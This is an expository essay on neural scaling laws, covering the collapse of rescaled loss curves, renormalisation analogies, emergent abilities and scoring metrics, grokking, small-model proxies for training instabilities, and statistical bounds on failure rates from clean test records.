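Researchers usually use the scaling law to predict a single number, the final loss. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found that the entire loss curves of small and large models can have the same shape.

They trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters to predict either chess moves or the next element of small images. They used μP and lengthened training with size, following the best split of computation. They then rescaled each curve in three steps:

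1. Measure time as a fraction x of that model's full training, so that every run goes from 0 to 1.
2. Subtract the estimated irreducible loss L₀.
3. Divide by the run's own reducible loss at the end of training.

After this, the curves for different sizes lay almost on top of one another. Physicists call this a scaling collapse.

The scaling law explains why the condition on training length matters. At the best split, the two shortages are in a fixed proportion r = ν/μ at the end of training. At fraction x, the training term is x^(−μ) times its final value, while the size term has not changed. The rescaled curve is therefore

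ℓ(x) = (r x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1),

which doesn't contain N. The table uses the earlier example with exponents of 0.5 and compares the best rule, t = N, with a rule that gives large models too much training.

| Rule | Model size | Reducible loss after a quarter of training | At the end | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = N | 100 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| t = N | 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 1.50 |
| t = N^1.2 | 100 | 0.226 | 0.163 | 1.39 |
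| t = N^1.2 | 10,000 | 0.0180 | 0.0140 | 1.28 |

Qiu and colleagues saw the same kind of mismatch in the chess models when they raised the exponent linking data to size from 1.02 to 1.2. In a separate test on simpler networks, they replaced μP with one learning rate for all widths. The curves stopped matching even among small networks with nearly identical final losses, so comparing the curves exposed a scaling error that wasn't visible in the final losses.

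N still cancels out when models train past the best point for a given budget, as long as they all stop at the same multiple of their best length. For example, if every model trains for four times its best length, the training term shrinks by the same factor at every size.

### Smaller than the differences between random seeds

Two runs of the same model with different random seeds have slightly different losses. Qiu and colleagues used this variation as a baseline. They compared the relative spread of the rescaled curves across sizes and seeds with the relative spread of the reducible loss across seeds at a single size.

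With a constant learning rate, the spread between rescaled curves was similar to the variation between seeds for most of training. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end, the spread between curves dropped below the seed variation, in some cases for the last half of training. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse.

Part of the effect comes from dividing each curve by its own final value. A run with a higher loss than average at the halfway point tends to have a higher loss at the end too, and the division cancels the shared deviation. Suppose the loss varies by 1% between seeds at both points, with a correlation of 0.9. The ratio then varies by only √(2 × 0.1) × 1%, or about 0.45%. Lowering the learning rate helps because less new noise then accumulates between the two points.

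The rescaling removes the final loss, so the spread between curves at the end of training is zero by construction. Supercollapse therefore does not mean that small models predict a large model's loss more accurately than a repeat run would. A developer can get the shape of the loss curve from small runs, but needs a fitted scaling law or the large run itself to get the final loss.

The sum of power laws also fits only runs with a constant learning rate, because lowering the rate bends the curve. Qiu and colleagues explain why the bent curves still match across model sizes. At any moment, noise in training adds an amount of loss roughly proportional to the learning rate times the variance of the gradient estimates. That variance, divided by the reducible loss, was nearly the same function of x at every size, so changing the schedule multiplies every model's curve by nearly the same factor.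 With one fitted constant, this relation predicted the image models' curves across several schedules, sizes and training lengths.

Qiu and colleagues regard collapse as evidence for a joint limit in which the agreement lasts throughout training, whereas Vyas and colleagues saw a separation late in training. However, the largest transformer Qiu's team tested was only eight times the size of the smallest, and their explanation assumes the power laws. They call the experiments a proof of concept and ask for tests at larger scale.

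### Image generators and language models

Chickering and colleagues tested collapse on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Their models had 60 million to 2 billion parameters. To make the best use of computation, they needed about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the usual figure for language models. The rescaled curves of six models followed a common path.

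The comparison with random seeds covered only three model sizes (60, 120 and 250 million parameters), with four runs each. Within the first 15% of training, differences between sizes fell to the level of variation between seeds, and they stayed at or below it. This supports the finding in a very different kind of model, but the test was not demanding, because diffusion losses are so noisy. For the 250-million model, variation between batches was four to seven times the improvement over 10,000 steps. Chickering and colleagues had also excluded the smallest model from their scaling-law fit as an outlier.

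The results also show that the best joint limit of model and data size depends on the metric. Data should grow faster than the model for FID, which compares a set of generated images with real ones, but more slowly than the model for CLIPScore, which rates how well an image matches its caption.

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, took the idea to language models of practical design. Their Celerity family has five models, from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, which grow in width, depth and batch size together. They found that the curves match if three things are the same at every size:

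- the number of training tokens per parameter;
- the learning-rate schedule, as a function of the fraction of training completed;
- the timescale τ, which is the fraction of training over which the optimiser averages its updates.

The timescale is τ = B/(ηλD), where B is the number of tokens per step, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the total number of training tokens. Doubling the data while keeping the other settings fixed halves τ and changes the shape of the curve. The published curves of Meta's Llama 2 models do not collapse onto a single curve, because tokens per parameter and τ both varied across the family.

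Bergsma and colleagues trained Celerity models at 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter. At 20, the loss curves for different model sizes differed slightly early in training, and at 80 they matched closely. At 234, the larger models departed from the common curve late in training because their loss on the training data fell more than expected. Their loss on new data stayed close to the forecast.

The common curve also helped to find a fault. In the first run of the 1.8-billion-parameter model at 234 tokens per parameter, the loss rose visibly only after 90% of training. Comparing the run with the 500-million-parameter model showed that the problem had started at about 60%, when the job restarted on different computing resources. The cause was a numerical error that appeared only at certain batch sizes. After the error was fixed and training restarted from an earlier point, the run followed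 the reference closely.

The curves can also save computation during tuning. Bergsma and colleagues fitted a formula for the curve's shape to models with 111 million parameters, then used it to predict the final loss of larger models that were only partly trained. This let them choose a nearly ideal weight decay after 30% of training for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and after 10% for one with 3.3 billion.

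One detail doesn't fit the theory well. Bergsma and colleagues got the best match by dividing by the final loss without subtracting an irreducible part, L₀. Qiu and colleagues, however, found that leaving out the right subtraction spoiled the match. Over a limited range of losses, more than one rescaling may make the curves look alike, so a good match is weak evidence for any particular value of L₀.

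### How renormalisation explains sameness in physics

In physics, renormalisation can explain why systems that differ in detail behave alike at large scales. Hohm works through it for the Ising model, in which neighbouring spins interact.

Start with a line of spins. Let K be the strength of the coupling between neighbours divided by the temperature. The first step, coarse-graining, is to sum over both values of every second spin, which leaves half as many spins with a new effective coupling between them. The second step is to rescale, treating the remaining spins as an ordinary line of neighbours. The new coupling is

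K′ = ½ ln cosh(2K).

Starting from K = 1, repeating the steps gives K = 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. At large enough scales, the spins look independent at any temperature above zero, which is why Ising found no transition in a line of spins.

On a flat grid, removing half the spins creates new couplings between spins that are farther apart. Hohm keeps only two couplings, K between nearest neighbours and L between next-nearest ones, and uses the approximation

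K′ = 2K² + L,  L′ = K².

When K = 1/3 and L = 1/9, each step leaves both values unchanged. At this fixed point, which corresponds to the critical temperature, the system looks the same at every scale.

In one combination of K and L, a small departure from the fixed point grows by a factor of 1.72 per step, or about 230 over ten steps. In another, it shrinks to 0.39 of its size per step, and after ten steps it is less than a ten-thousandth of its original size. Physicists call details that grow "relevant" and details that shrink "irrelevant". Temperature is relevant, so the experimenter has to set it precisely to reach the critical point.

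Magnets that differ only in irrelevant details approach the same fixed point and have the same exponents near their critical temperatures. This is called universality. The growth factor, 1.72, also gives the exponents without measuring a magnet. Near the critical temperature, the distance over which spins influence one another grows with exponent ln(b)/ln(1.72), where b = √2 is the factor by which the spacing between spins grows at each step. This gives 0.64 instead of the exact value, 1, because keeping only two couplings is a crude approximation.

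### What carries over to networks

Hohm gives an example of exact coarse-graining in the restricted Boltzmann machine, an older network design with connections only between visible and hidden neurons. Summing over the hidden neurons gives an exact energy function for the visible ones. But this step doesn't necessarily change any length scale, so it doesn't provide the repeated rescaling that leads to a fixed point.

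For modern networks the comparison is mostly an analogy. Greenspan and colleagues propose looking for scales inside a trained model, such as the length of text over which a feature of the input matters. Their clearest example is a diffusion model, where high noise hides fine texture but leaves the overall composition visible. They also suggest that interpretability tools could work at adjustable resolution, with a coarse feature such as "scientist" splitting into individual scientists at a finer setting. If safety researchers could show that fine details stay irrelevant at a coarser level, they could ignore those details with some guarantee. The paper sets out a research agenda for reaching such guarantees.

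They explicitly do not count width, learning rate or the amount of data as directions for coarse-graining. This matters for scaling laws because a physicist who coarse-grains a magnet describes the same magnet at lower resolution, whereas a developer who compares small and large models compares separately trained networks. Nobody has shown that making a network larger acts like a renormalisation step.

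The two fields also explain collapse differently. In magnets, it follows from a fixed point, which also determines the exponents. For neural networks, Qiu and colleagues derive it from power laws with fitted exponents, though they suggest that theorists could try starting from collapse instead. Hohm notes that the exponents for language models depend only weakly on architecture, which resembles universality, but considers the numerical agreement less striking than in physics.

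### Can the exponents be derived?

Without a derivation, a developer can't say in advance when a fitted exponent will stop holding. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) partly fills the gap in theory that Simon and colleagues describe. When data is the limiting factor, it predicts an exponent of

α = γ/(2β),

where γ and β are exponents measured from the statistics of the text.

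The derivation uses two measurements of the data instead of a fit to a series of training runs, but those measurements also have errors. For the Wikipedia text, the available data covered only part of the range needed to estimate γ, and the stated uncertainty mainly reflects the choice of fitting window. If γ is 10% too high and β is 10% too low, α is about 20% too high. For an exponent near 0.1, the error is about 0.02, the same as in the forecasting example. The derivation may therefore explain the exponent but not predict it precisely enough for a long extrapolation.

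### Are the exponents too small?

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, accept the scaling laws but conclude from them that scaling can't make language models reliable enough for scientific work with any reasonable amount of resources. They treat loss as an error and take 0.1 as a generous estimate of the exponents. Halving the error then takes about 1,000 times the resources, and reducing it tenfold takes 10 billion times. By comparison, averaging random samples takes only 100 times as many samples for a tenfold reduction, because its error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

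The arithmetic is right, but the formula leaves out the irreducible loss. In the earlier example, fitting a pure power law gave an exponent of 0.062, although the reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.15. Reducing that loss tenfold would take about 5 million times the computation by the true curve, and about 10^16 times by the pure power law. Five million times is still a very large increase, so the correction weakens the argument but does not refute it.

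A more serious problem is inferring error from loss, which Coveney and Succi themselves say is not entirely correct. A slightly wrong guess about the next word is often harmless, and a very low loss can be a sign of overfitting. Small changes in loss can also have large effects over a long text. Loss is the average of −ln(probability) for each correct token, so lowering it from 2.0 to 1.9 makes a typical 100-token passage about 22,000 (e^10) times more probable. A 5% fall in loss therefore need not be a 5% improvement in use, though this calculation doesn't show that the model's answers become correct. Coveney and Succi also leave out models trained to reason, for which they consider loss an even weaker measure of performance.

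*Coupled Scaling* (2026) argues that an apparent limit to improvement applies only to a particular task, design and range of budgets. It also proposes ways to distinguish causes that can look the same over a narrow range of budgets. If longer training restores the earlier rate of improvement, the cause was a temporary bottleneck. If a different design improves faster on the same data, the old design was probably the obstacle. If several good designs level off at the same loss, the data or the task is more likely to be the limit, although confirming this takes a wide range of budgets.

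## Can a smooth trend hide an abrupt change in behaviour?

A model's loss can fall smoothly while one of its behaviours changes abruptly, because the loss is an average over many predictions and the behaviour may affect only a few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a particular skill, and the model's probability for the right answer on those tokens rises from 1% to 99%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.01, but the average loss falls by only about 0.0005. If the average is around 2, doubling the model's size lowers it by about 0.1, roughly 200 times as much.

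A curve that looks smooth can consist entirely of abrupt steps. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 output bits, each of which depended on three of 16 input bits. The overall loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped sharply when the network suddenly learned a single output. The steps are easy to see with 16 outputs, but if a model learned 10,000 skills this way at different times, each step would be too small to notice.

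### Abilities missing from small models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As model size increases, scores stay near chance and then rise well above it. In a test of short sums, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Models from Google's LaMDA family did so until they reached 68 billion, so the size at which an ability appears can differ between model families. Wei and colleagues add that better training data might lower that size.

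The Word in Context test, in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how a reasonable extrapolation can fail. GPT-3 did no better than chance with one worked example, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, which kept the same basic design, later scored well above chance at 540 billion parameters.

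### How much does the scoring rule explain?

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that abrupt jumps in measured ability come from the researcher's choice of metric. For example, a ten-token answer might count as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability 0.5, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.001. That rises to 0.35 when the per-token probability is 0.9, and to 0.90 when it is 0.99.

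Now let the loss per token halve with every tenfold increase in model size, which is a plain power law.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Accuracy per token | Ten-token answers fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 100 million | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| 1 billion | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 10 billion | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 100 billion | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model has a 91% chance of scoring zero, so the last column can make the ability seem to appear suddenly. Results from real models give this account some support. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer's team changed the metric for addition problems, the sequence of digits became more accurate as models got larger, without a sudden jump.

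The jump in the last column is still real, because someone who needs a ten-digit account number needs all ten digits. We can forecast the jump by extrapolating the loss per token and then converting it to a score, but the conversion magnifies errors. If the forecast of the loss at 10 billion parameters is off by 20%, the predicted score could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.50.

Predicting whole-answer accuracy from per-token accuracy also assumes that errors are independent. If a model gets 90% of tokens right and its errors fall at random, it gets about 35% of ten-token answers fully right. Another model with the same per-token accuracy could get every token right on 90% of the questions and every token wrong on the rest, so 90% of its answers would be fully right. A developer who knows only the per-token average can't tell which of the two a larger model will resemble.

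Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that the loss on the right answers improved even in small models whose scores stayed near chance. They pointed out that this improvement neither explains the jumps in score nor predicts the model size at which they occur, and that scores also jump on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is not a long string.

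The 2024 paper *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* examined the objection on two such tests, MMLU and C-Eval, by replacing accuracy with two continuous scores. The first was the probability given to the correct option, and the second was the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth, summed over the options. With four options, guessing gives 0.25 on the first and 0.75 on the second. Both scores stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value and then began to improve, just as accuracy did. This threshold is useful once it is known, but a developer whose models all have losses above it sees only flat scores.

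The scoring rule therefore explains many of the reported jumps, but not all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reaches the same conclusion, citing sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations during single training runs.

### Same recipe, different abilities

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of copies of a model that differed only in random seed. In their main test, they trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the copies split into two groups, one that handled the longer sums well and one that mostly failed.

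As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the share of successful copies rose gradually. An experimenter who trains one network per size can easily mistake this gradual rise for a sudden jump. If three small networks have success probabilities of 5%, 10% and 20%, there is a 68% chance that all three fail. A fourth, larger network with an 80% chance will probably succeed, and the graph will show a jump.

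There was also a real threshold. No copies succeeded until the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, and at that point some abruptly did very well. Most copies succeeded only at a larger size, so single runs would probably have missed the threshold.

To check whether the scoring rule had caused the split, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer, and still found the two groups.

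Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers started with Qwen2.5, a family of already trained models, and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained 80 versions on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions.

| Model | Share of MMLU questions in the data | Result across 80 random starts |
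|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | Most near zero, without valid multiple-choice answers |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | Split between near zero and chance level or better |
| 0.5 billion | More than 20% | All around chance level or better |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All around chance level or better |

The 10% group also split when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on MMLU instead of accuracy (p < 0.001). The training loss of the same kind of model formed a single smooth cluster, so it did not show the split. Most of the change came from learning to answer in the right format, and the versions shared almost all their starting weights, so this is weaker evidence than 80 separate training runs would be.

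Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten complete training runs at each size. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to do it, but at widely different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

These results are a failure of self-averaging. Let a run score 1 if it acquires an ability, with probability q, and 0 otherwise. The average over runs is q and the variance is q(1 − q), so the variance divided by the squared mean is

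(1 − q)/q.

Size affects this ratio only through q, so at q = 0.5 the ratio is 1 whether the network has a thousand neurons or a billion. The loss behaves differently because it adds up many abilities. If a model acquires each of 10,000 equally important abilities independently with probability 0.5, the share it acquires is 50%, give or take half a percentage point. The total is almost the same in every run, even though the particular abilities acquired vary.

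The ratio does go to zero if q approaches 1, as it seems to in the larger Pythia and Qwen models. Wiseman and Domany's magnets showed a similar pattern, with samples that differed at the critical point and were similar far from it. But a larger network can also be less predictable than a small one. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different grammatical rules. Nearly all the three-layer networks scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the rules. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

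### Forecasting scores on particular tests

Developers would like to predict a large model's test scores as they predict its loss. The usual method has two steps. They first forecast the loss, then convert it into a score with a simple curve fitted to small models, such as

score = a × e^(cx) + b,

where x is a measure of loss on a chosen set of texts.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study that had used this method. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to extrapolate. So these 28 are not all cases of sudden emergence, and some might look regular with more questions or more runs.

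The choice of texts for measuring the loss also mattered. When the loss was measured on one set of texts, models trained on the RedPajama collection appeared to do better on a conversation test than models trained on the C4 collection with the same loss. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models appeared to do better. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tests and found clearly different trends on three of them. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. The two studies used different numbers of answer choices for this test, among other differences. On another test, one study showed no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

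They used existing data and caution that better methods might make scores more predictable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tried one such method. It trained a small neural network on the records of 144 training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets, to forecast scores without choosing a formula. For each new run, the forecaster received the test scores from the first 20% of training and the model's probabilities on 256,000 separate tokens, and predicted the scores for the remaining 80%.

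Across 66 tests, the forecaster's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the standard S-shaped curve, even though the curve was given the true future loss. In predicting which of two runs would end with the higher score, the forecaster was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the curve. It also worked on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, although the largest model in its training data had one billion.

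Most of the improvement came from the run's own early scores, and only about a tenth from the token probabilities. The method therefore mainly extrapolates from short training to long training, and it cannot forecast a model before its training begins.

An average error can also hide a single large miss. If the forecasts for 65 tests were each off by 1.5 points and the last by 34, the average error would still be 1.99 points. Hu and colleagues did train the forecaster to give ranges as well as single values, and its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time. They tested only multiple-choice and similar tasks, so we don't yet know whether the method works when a model writes long answers.

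*Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), relies on a more optimistic finding from earlier work, that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data. That condition fits the problems researchers had when comparing models trained on different datasets. The finding is harder to reconcile with Zhao's experiments on random seeds, where runs with similar training losses had different abilities. It may hold for average scores on broad tests but fail for an ability that a model is only just large enough to learn.

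### Accuracy that arrives late

Behaviour can also change abruptly when a network of fixed size is trained for longer. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small artificial datasets that followed an exact rule. In some cases, accuracy on new examples rose from chance to perfect long after the networks had fitted their training examples perfectly. Power and colleagues call this grokking. The smaller the dataset, the more training the networks needed to do well on new examples.

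*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes the delay to the overall size of the weights. Large weights let a network fit its training examples in many ways, so training loss is low at any size above some minimum. Loss on new examples is low only within a narrower range of sizes. A network whose weights start above that range can fit the training data quickly, but its loss on new examples stays high until weight decay shrinks the weights into the range.

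A simple calculation shows how long this can take. Once the training loss is near zero, the weights shrink by a fraction ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. To fall from size w₀ to size w*, they need

T = ln(w₀/w*) / (ηλ)

steps. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and weights four times too large, T is about 14,000. Reducing the weight decay tenfold makes it about 140,000. An experimenter who stopped after 10,000 steps would see perfect training accuracy and chance-level test accuracy in both cases, with nothing in either number to suggest that more training would help.

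Liu and colleagues used this account to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from the artificial tasks where it was first seen. So the delay depends on the set-up and can be avoided. It is less clear how the idea applies to language models that see each text only once.

Researchers often call such jumps phase transitions. In physics, a phase transition becomes sharper as the system grows, so a jump in a network of one size isn't enough to establish one. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking, a delayed rise in accuracy, in linear regression, which has no hidden neurons. Grokking therefore needn't be a collective effect of many interacting neurons. Some cases may still be phase transitions, but the delay alone is poor evidence that they are.

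### Do internal measurements give warning?

If Liu and colleagues are right, the size of the weights declines steadily while test accuracy stays at chance, so an experimenter who knew the critical size could predict the jump in accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for such internal measures of progress whenever someone claims that an ability has emerged. It also advises testing easy and hard questions separately, since mixing them can create an apparent threshold.

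The Pythia results are less encouraging. For each run, Baherwani and colleagues compared the last saved copy of the model without an ability to the first one with it. In the later copy, certain attention heads had changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on particular words, such as the previous one. When the researchers forced the 16 most influential heads of the earlier copy to use the later attention patterns, that copy gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that the earlier copy lacked the ability because it lacked these patterns. But the patterns appeared together with the ability rather than before it, at least in copies saved 1,000 steps apart.

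*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that several continuous measures of a model's text, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. This makes a scoring artefact unlikely, but because the measures changed together, none gave advance warning of the others.

Physicists usually identify a new state of matter by an order parameter, a quantity such as magnetization that is zero on one side of the transition and nonzero on the other. For most abilities of a language model, nobody knows what the corresponding quantity would be. *Emergence* (2025) notes that predicting new states is extremely hard even for materials, which scientists understand far better than language models.

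### Making a small model fail like a large one

Training failures are easier to predict, because researchers have found internal quantities that can be used to detect them in advance. When trained with settings that work well for small transformers, some large ones diverge, meaning that their loss rises instead of falling. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced two of these failures in small models by raising the learning rate.

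The first concerns attention. A transformer computes how much each word draws on another by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and converting the resulting scores into proportions. If the queries and keys both double in size, the scores quadruple. Very large scores put all the attention on a single word, and training fails. This problem had appeared in an image model with 22 billion parameters. Wortsman and colleagues found it in far smaller models too, but only at higher learning rates, and it began at lower learning rates as the models grew. Rescaling the queries and keys before multiplying them had fixed the problem in the large model, and it worked equally well in the small ones.

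In the second failure, the raw scores for the possible next words drift to very negative values. This failure appeared in a model with only 2.4 million parameters, and the known remedy again fixed it.

They then recorded the largest attention score early in training, after 2,000 steps, for models of different sizes and learning rates. Every run with a score above about 10,000 had diverged. They fitted a curve to the smaller models and used it to predict that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed this score at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained that model, and it diverged. Its largest attention score was also close to the value on the fitted curve.

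In a separate test, researchers artificially set the attention scores in a model with 10 million parameters. Its loss got worse when the scores reached about 1,000, and by 10,000 it was worse than that of a model with no attention. The test could therefore show which scores were harmful using a small model that would not have reached them by itself.

They also looked for a failure that nobody had described before. Adam, the usual training algorithm, divides each weight's average gradient by its typical size plus a small constant ε, which is 10^(−8) by default. Gradients of size 10^(−6) produce 99% of the intended step, gradients of 10^(−8) produce 50%, and gradients of 10^(−9) only 9%. As models grew, gradients shrank smoothly towards a size at which ε would change training, and in the largest model at the highest learning rate, they were about as small as ε. Lowering ε to 10^(−15) improved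 the loss of the 4.8-billion-parameter model.

Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence but did not examine sudden spikes in the loss. In their tests, μP kept the best learning rate stable but did not prevent failures at high learning rates, so a setting can transfer well even as the margin of safety around it shrinks.

Small models can also mislead in the opposite way, by looking irregular just because nobody has tuned them well. In their 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues tuned language models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, they could not fit a usable scaling law to the small models. The law became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Only 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

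Wortsman and colleagues found that larger models were more sensitive to the learning rate, which seems to contradict this result, but the two studies measured different things. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the loss in performance over a fixed range of learning rates that included very high ones, whereas Lourie and colleagues counted how many combinations of settings were nearly ideal. A large model could have more good settings and still fail sooner at extreme ones.

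The same approach may work for some abilities. In the Qwen experiment, adding MMLU questions to the data had much the same effect as using a larger model, so researchers could make a small model show the split and then the reliable success. Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which training directly on a task brought out an ability in smaller models than usual. In both cases, the researchers already knew which ability to look for.

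## What can a clean test record say about a larger or longer deployment?

A developer who knows which failure to look for can test a finished model for it directly. But a short test will usually miss a rare failure, so a clean record is good evidence only against failure rates above some level, and that level depends on the number of trials.

### The rule of three

Let a model fail with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the failure rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely, set

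(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the borderline rate is

p ≈ 3/n.

After n clean trials, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of operations with no deaths or complications.

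The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of tests this long would come out clean. It is not the probability that this model's rate is below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what the developer knew before the test.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
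| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

To promise no more than one expected failure in a deployment of m uses, a developer needs 3m clean trials, so the test must be three times as large as the deployment.

For a system that runs continuously, we count hours instead of trials. If it fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of t hours without failure is e^(−λt), and the upper bound on λ is 3/t. A thousand copies running for one hour each provide as much evidence as one copy running for 1,000 hours, but only if the hazard rate (the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far) stays the same throughout a run.

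Treating a cautious upper bound as the expected failure rate can lead to a bad decision. Suppose an old model fails once in 1,000 uses and a new one has passed 1,000 trials. A planner who takes the upper bound of 3 in 1,000 as the new model's failure rate will keep the old model, even though the old model would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 trials. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against this use of upper bounds and recommends working with the whole range of plausible rates.

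The rule also assumes that trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study software in which one failure changes the chance that the next execution fails. Let x be the overall failure rate and c the chance that another failure follows a failure. For the overall rate to stay at x, a failure must follow a success with probability x(1 − c)/(1 − x). The chance of a clean record is then about e^(−x(1−c)n), and the bound becomes

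x ≈ 3 / ((1 − c) × n).

With c = 0.99, failures come in runs of about 100, and 3 million clean trials support a bound on the failure rate no tighter than 1 in 10,000. Similarly, if a language model's failures depend mainly on the prompt, 3 million answers to 3,000 prompts may provide little more evidence than 3,000 trials.

### Even odds

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that a deployment will go well, which the rule of three doesn't give. The calculation requires a prior, which is the weight an observer gives to each possible failure rate before the test. To represent an observer who knows nothing, the paper gives every rate λ the same weight.

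After t₀ hours without failure, we multiply the weight of each rate by e^(−λt₀), the chance that it would have produced the clean record. Scaled to a total of 1, the weights are t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of a further t hours without failure is the average of e^(−λt) under these weights:

∫ t₀ e^(−λt₀) e^(−λt) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t),

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards. When t equals t₀, the chance is 1/2. A clean month gives even odds of another clean month and a 1 in 13 chance of a clean year after that. For separate trials, the same reasoning gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) as the chance of m more clean trials after n. After 1,000 clean queries, the chance of getting through a billion more would be about one in a million.

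Littlewood and Strigini admit that their prior is rather unrealistic. It gives rates between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as much weight as rates between 0 and 1. Other priors meant to express ignorance favour low rates. If the weight on a failure rate λ is proportional to λ^(a−1), the chance of a further t clean hours after t₀ clean hours becomes (t₀/(t₀ + t))^a.

| Value of a | Chance of another clean period as long as the test | Chance of one 1,000 times as long |
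|---|---|---|
| 1 (all rates equal) | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 50% |

At a = 0, the total weight is infinite and the method gives no usable answer. So the even odds result from one particular prior. The choice of prior has a moderate effect on the answer for a deployment as long as the test, but almost entirely determines it for one 1,000 times as long.

Littlewood and Strigini give an example of how little a clean test can contribute. An observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. Under one prior that leads to this conclusion, the observer put the chance at 45.8% before the test, so the test raised it by about four percentage points.

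### How long would direct testing take?

Large fleets need very low failure rates because the risk adds up over all their flying hours. Civil aircraft are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this rate means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

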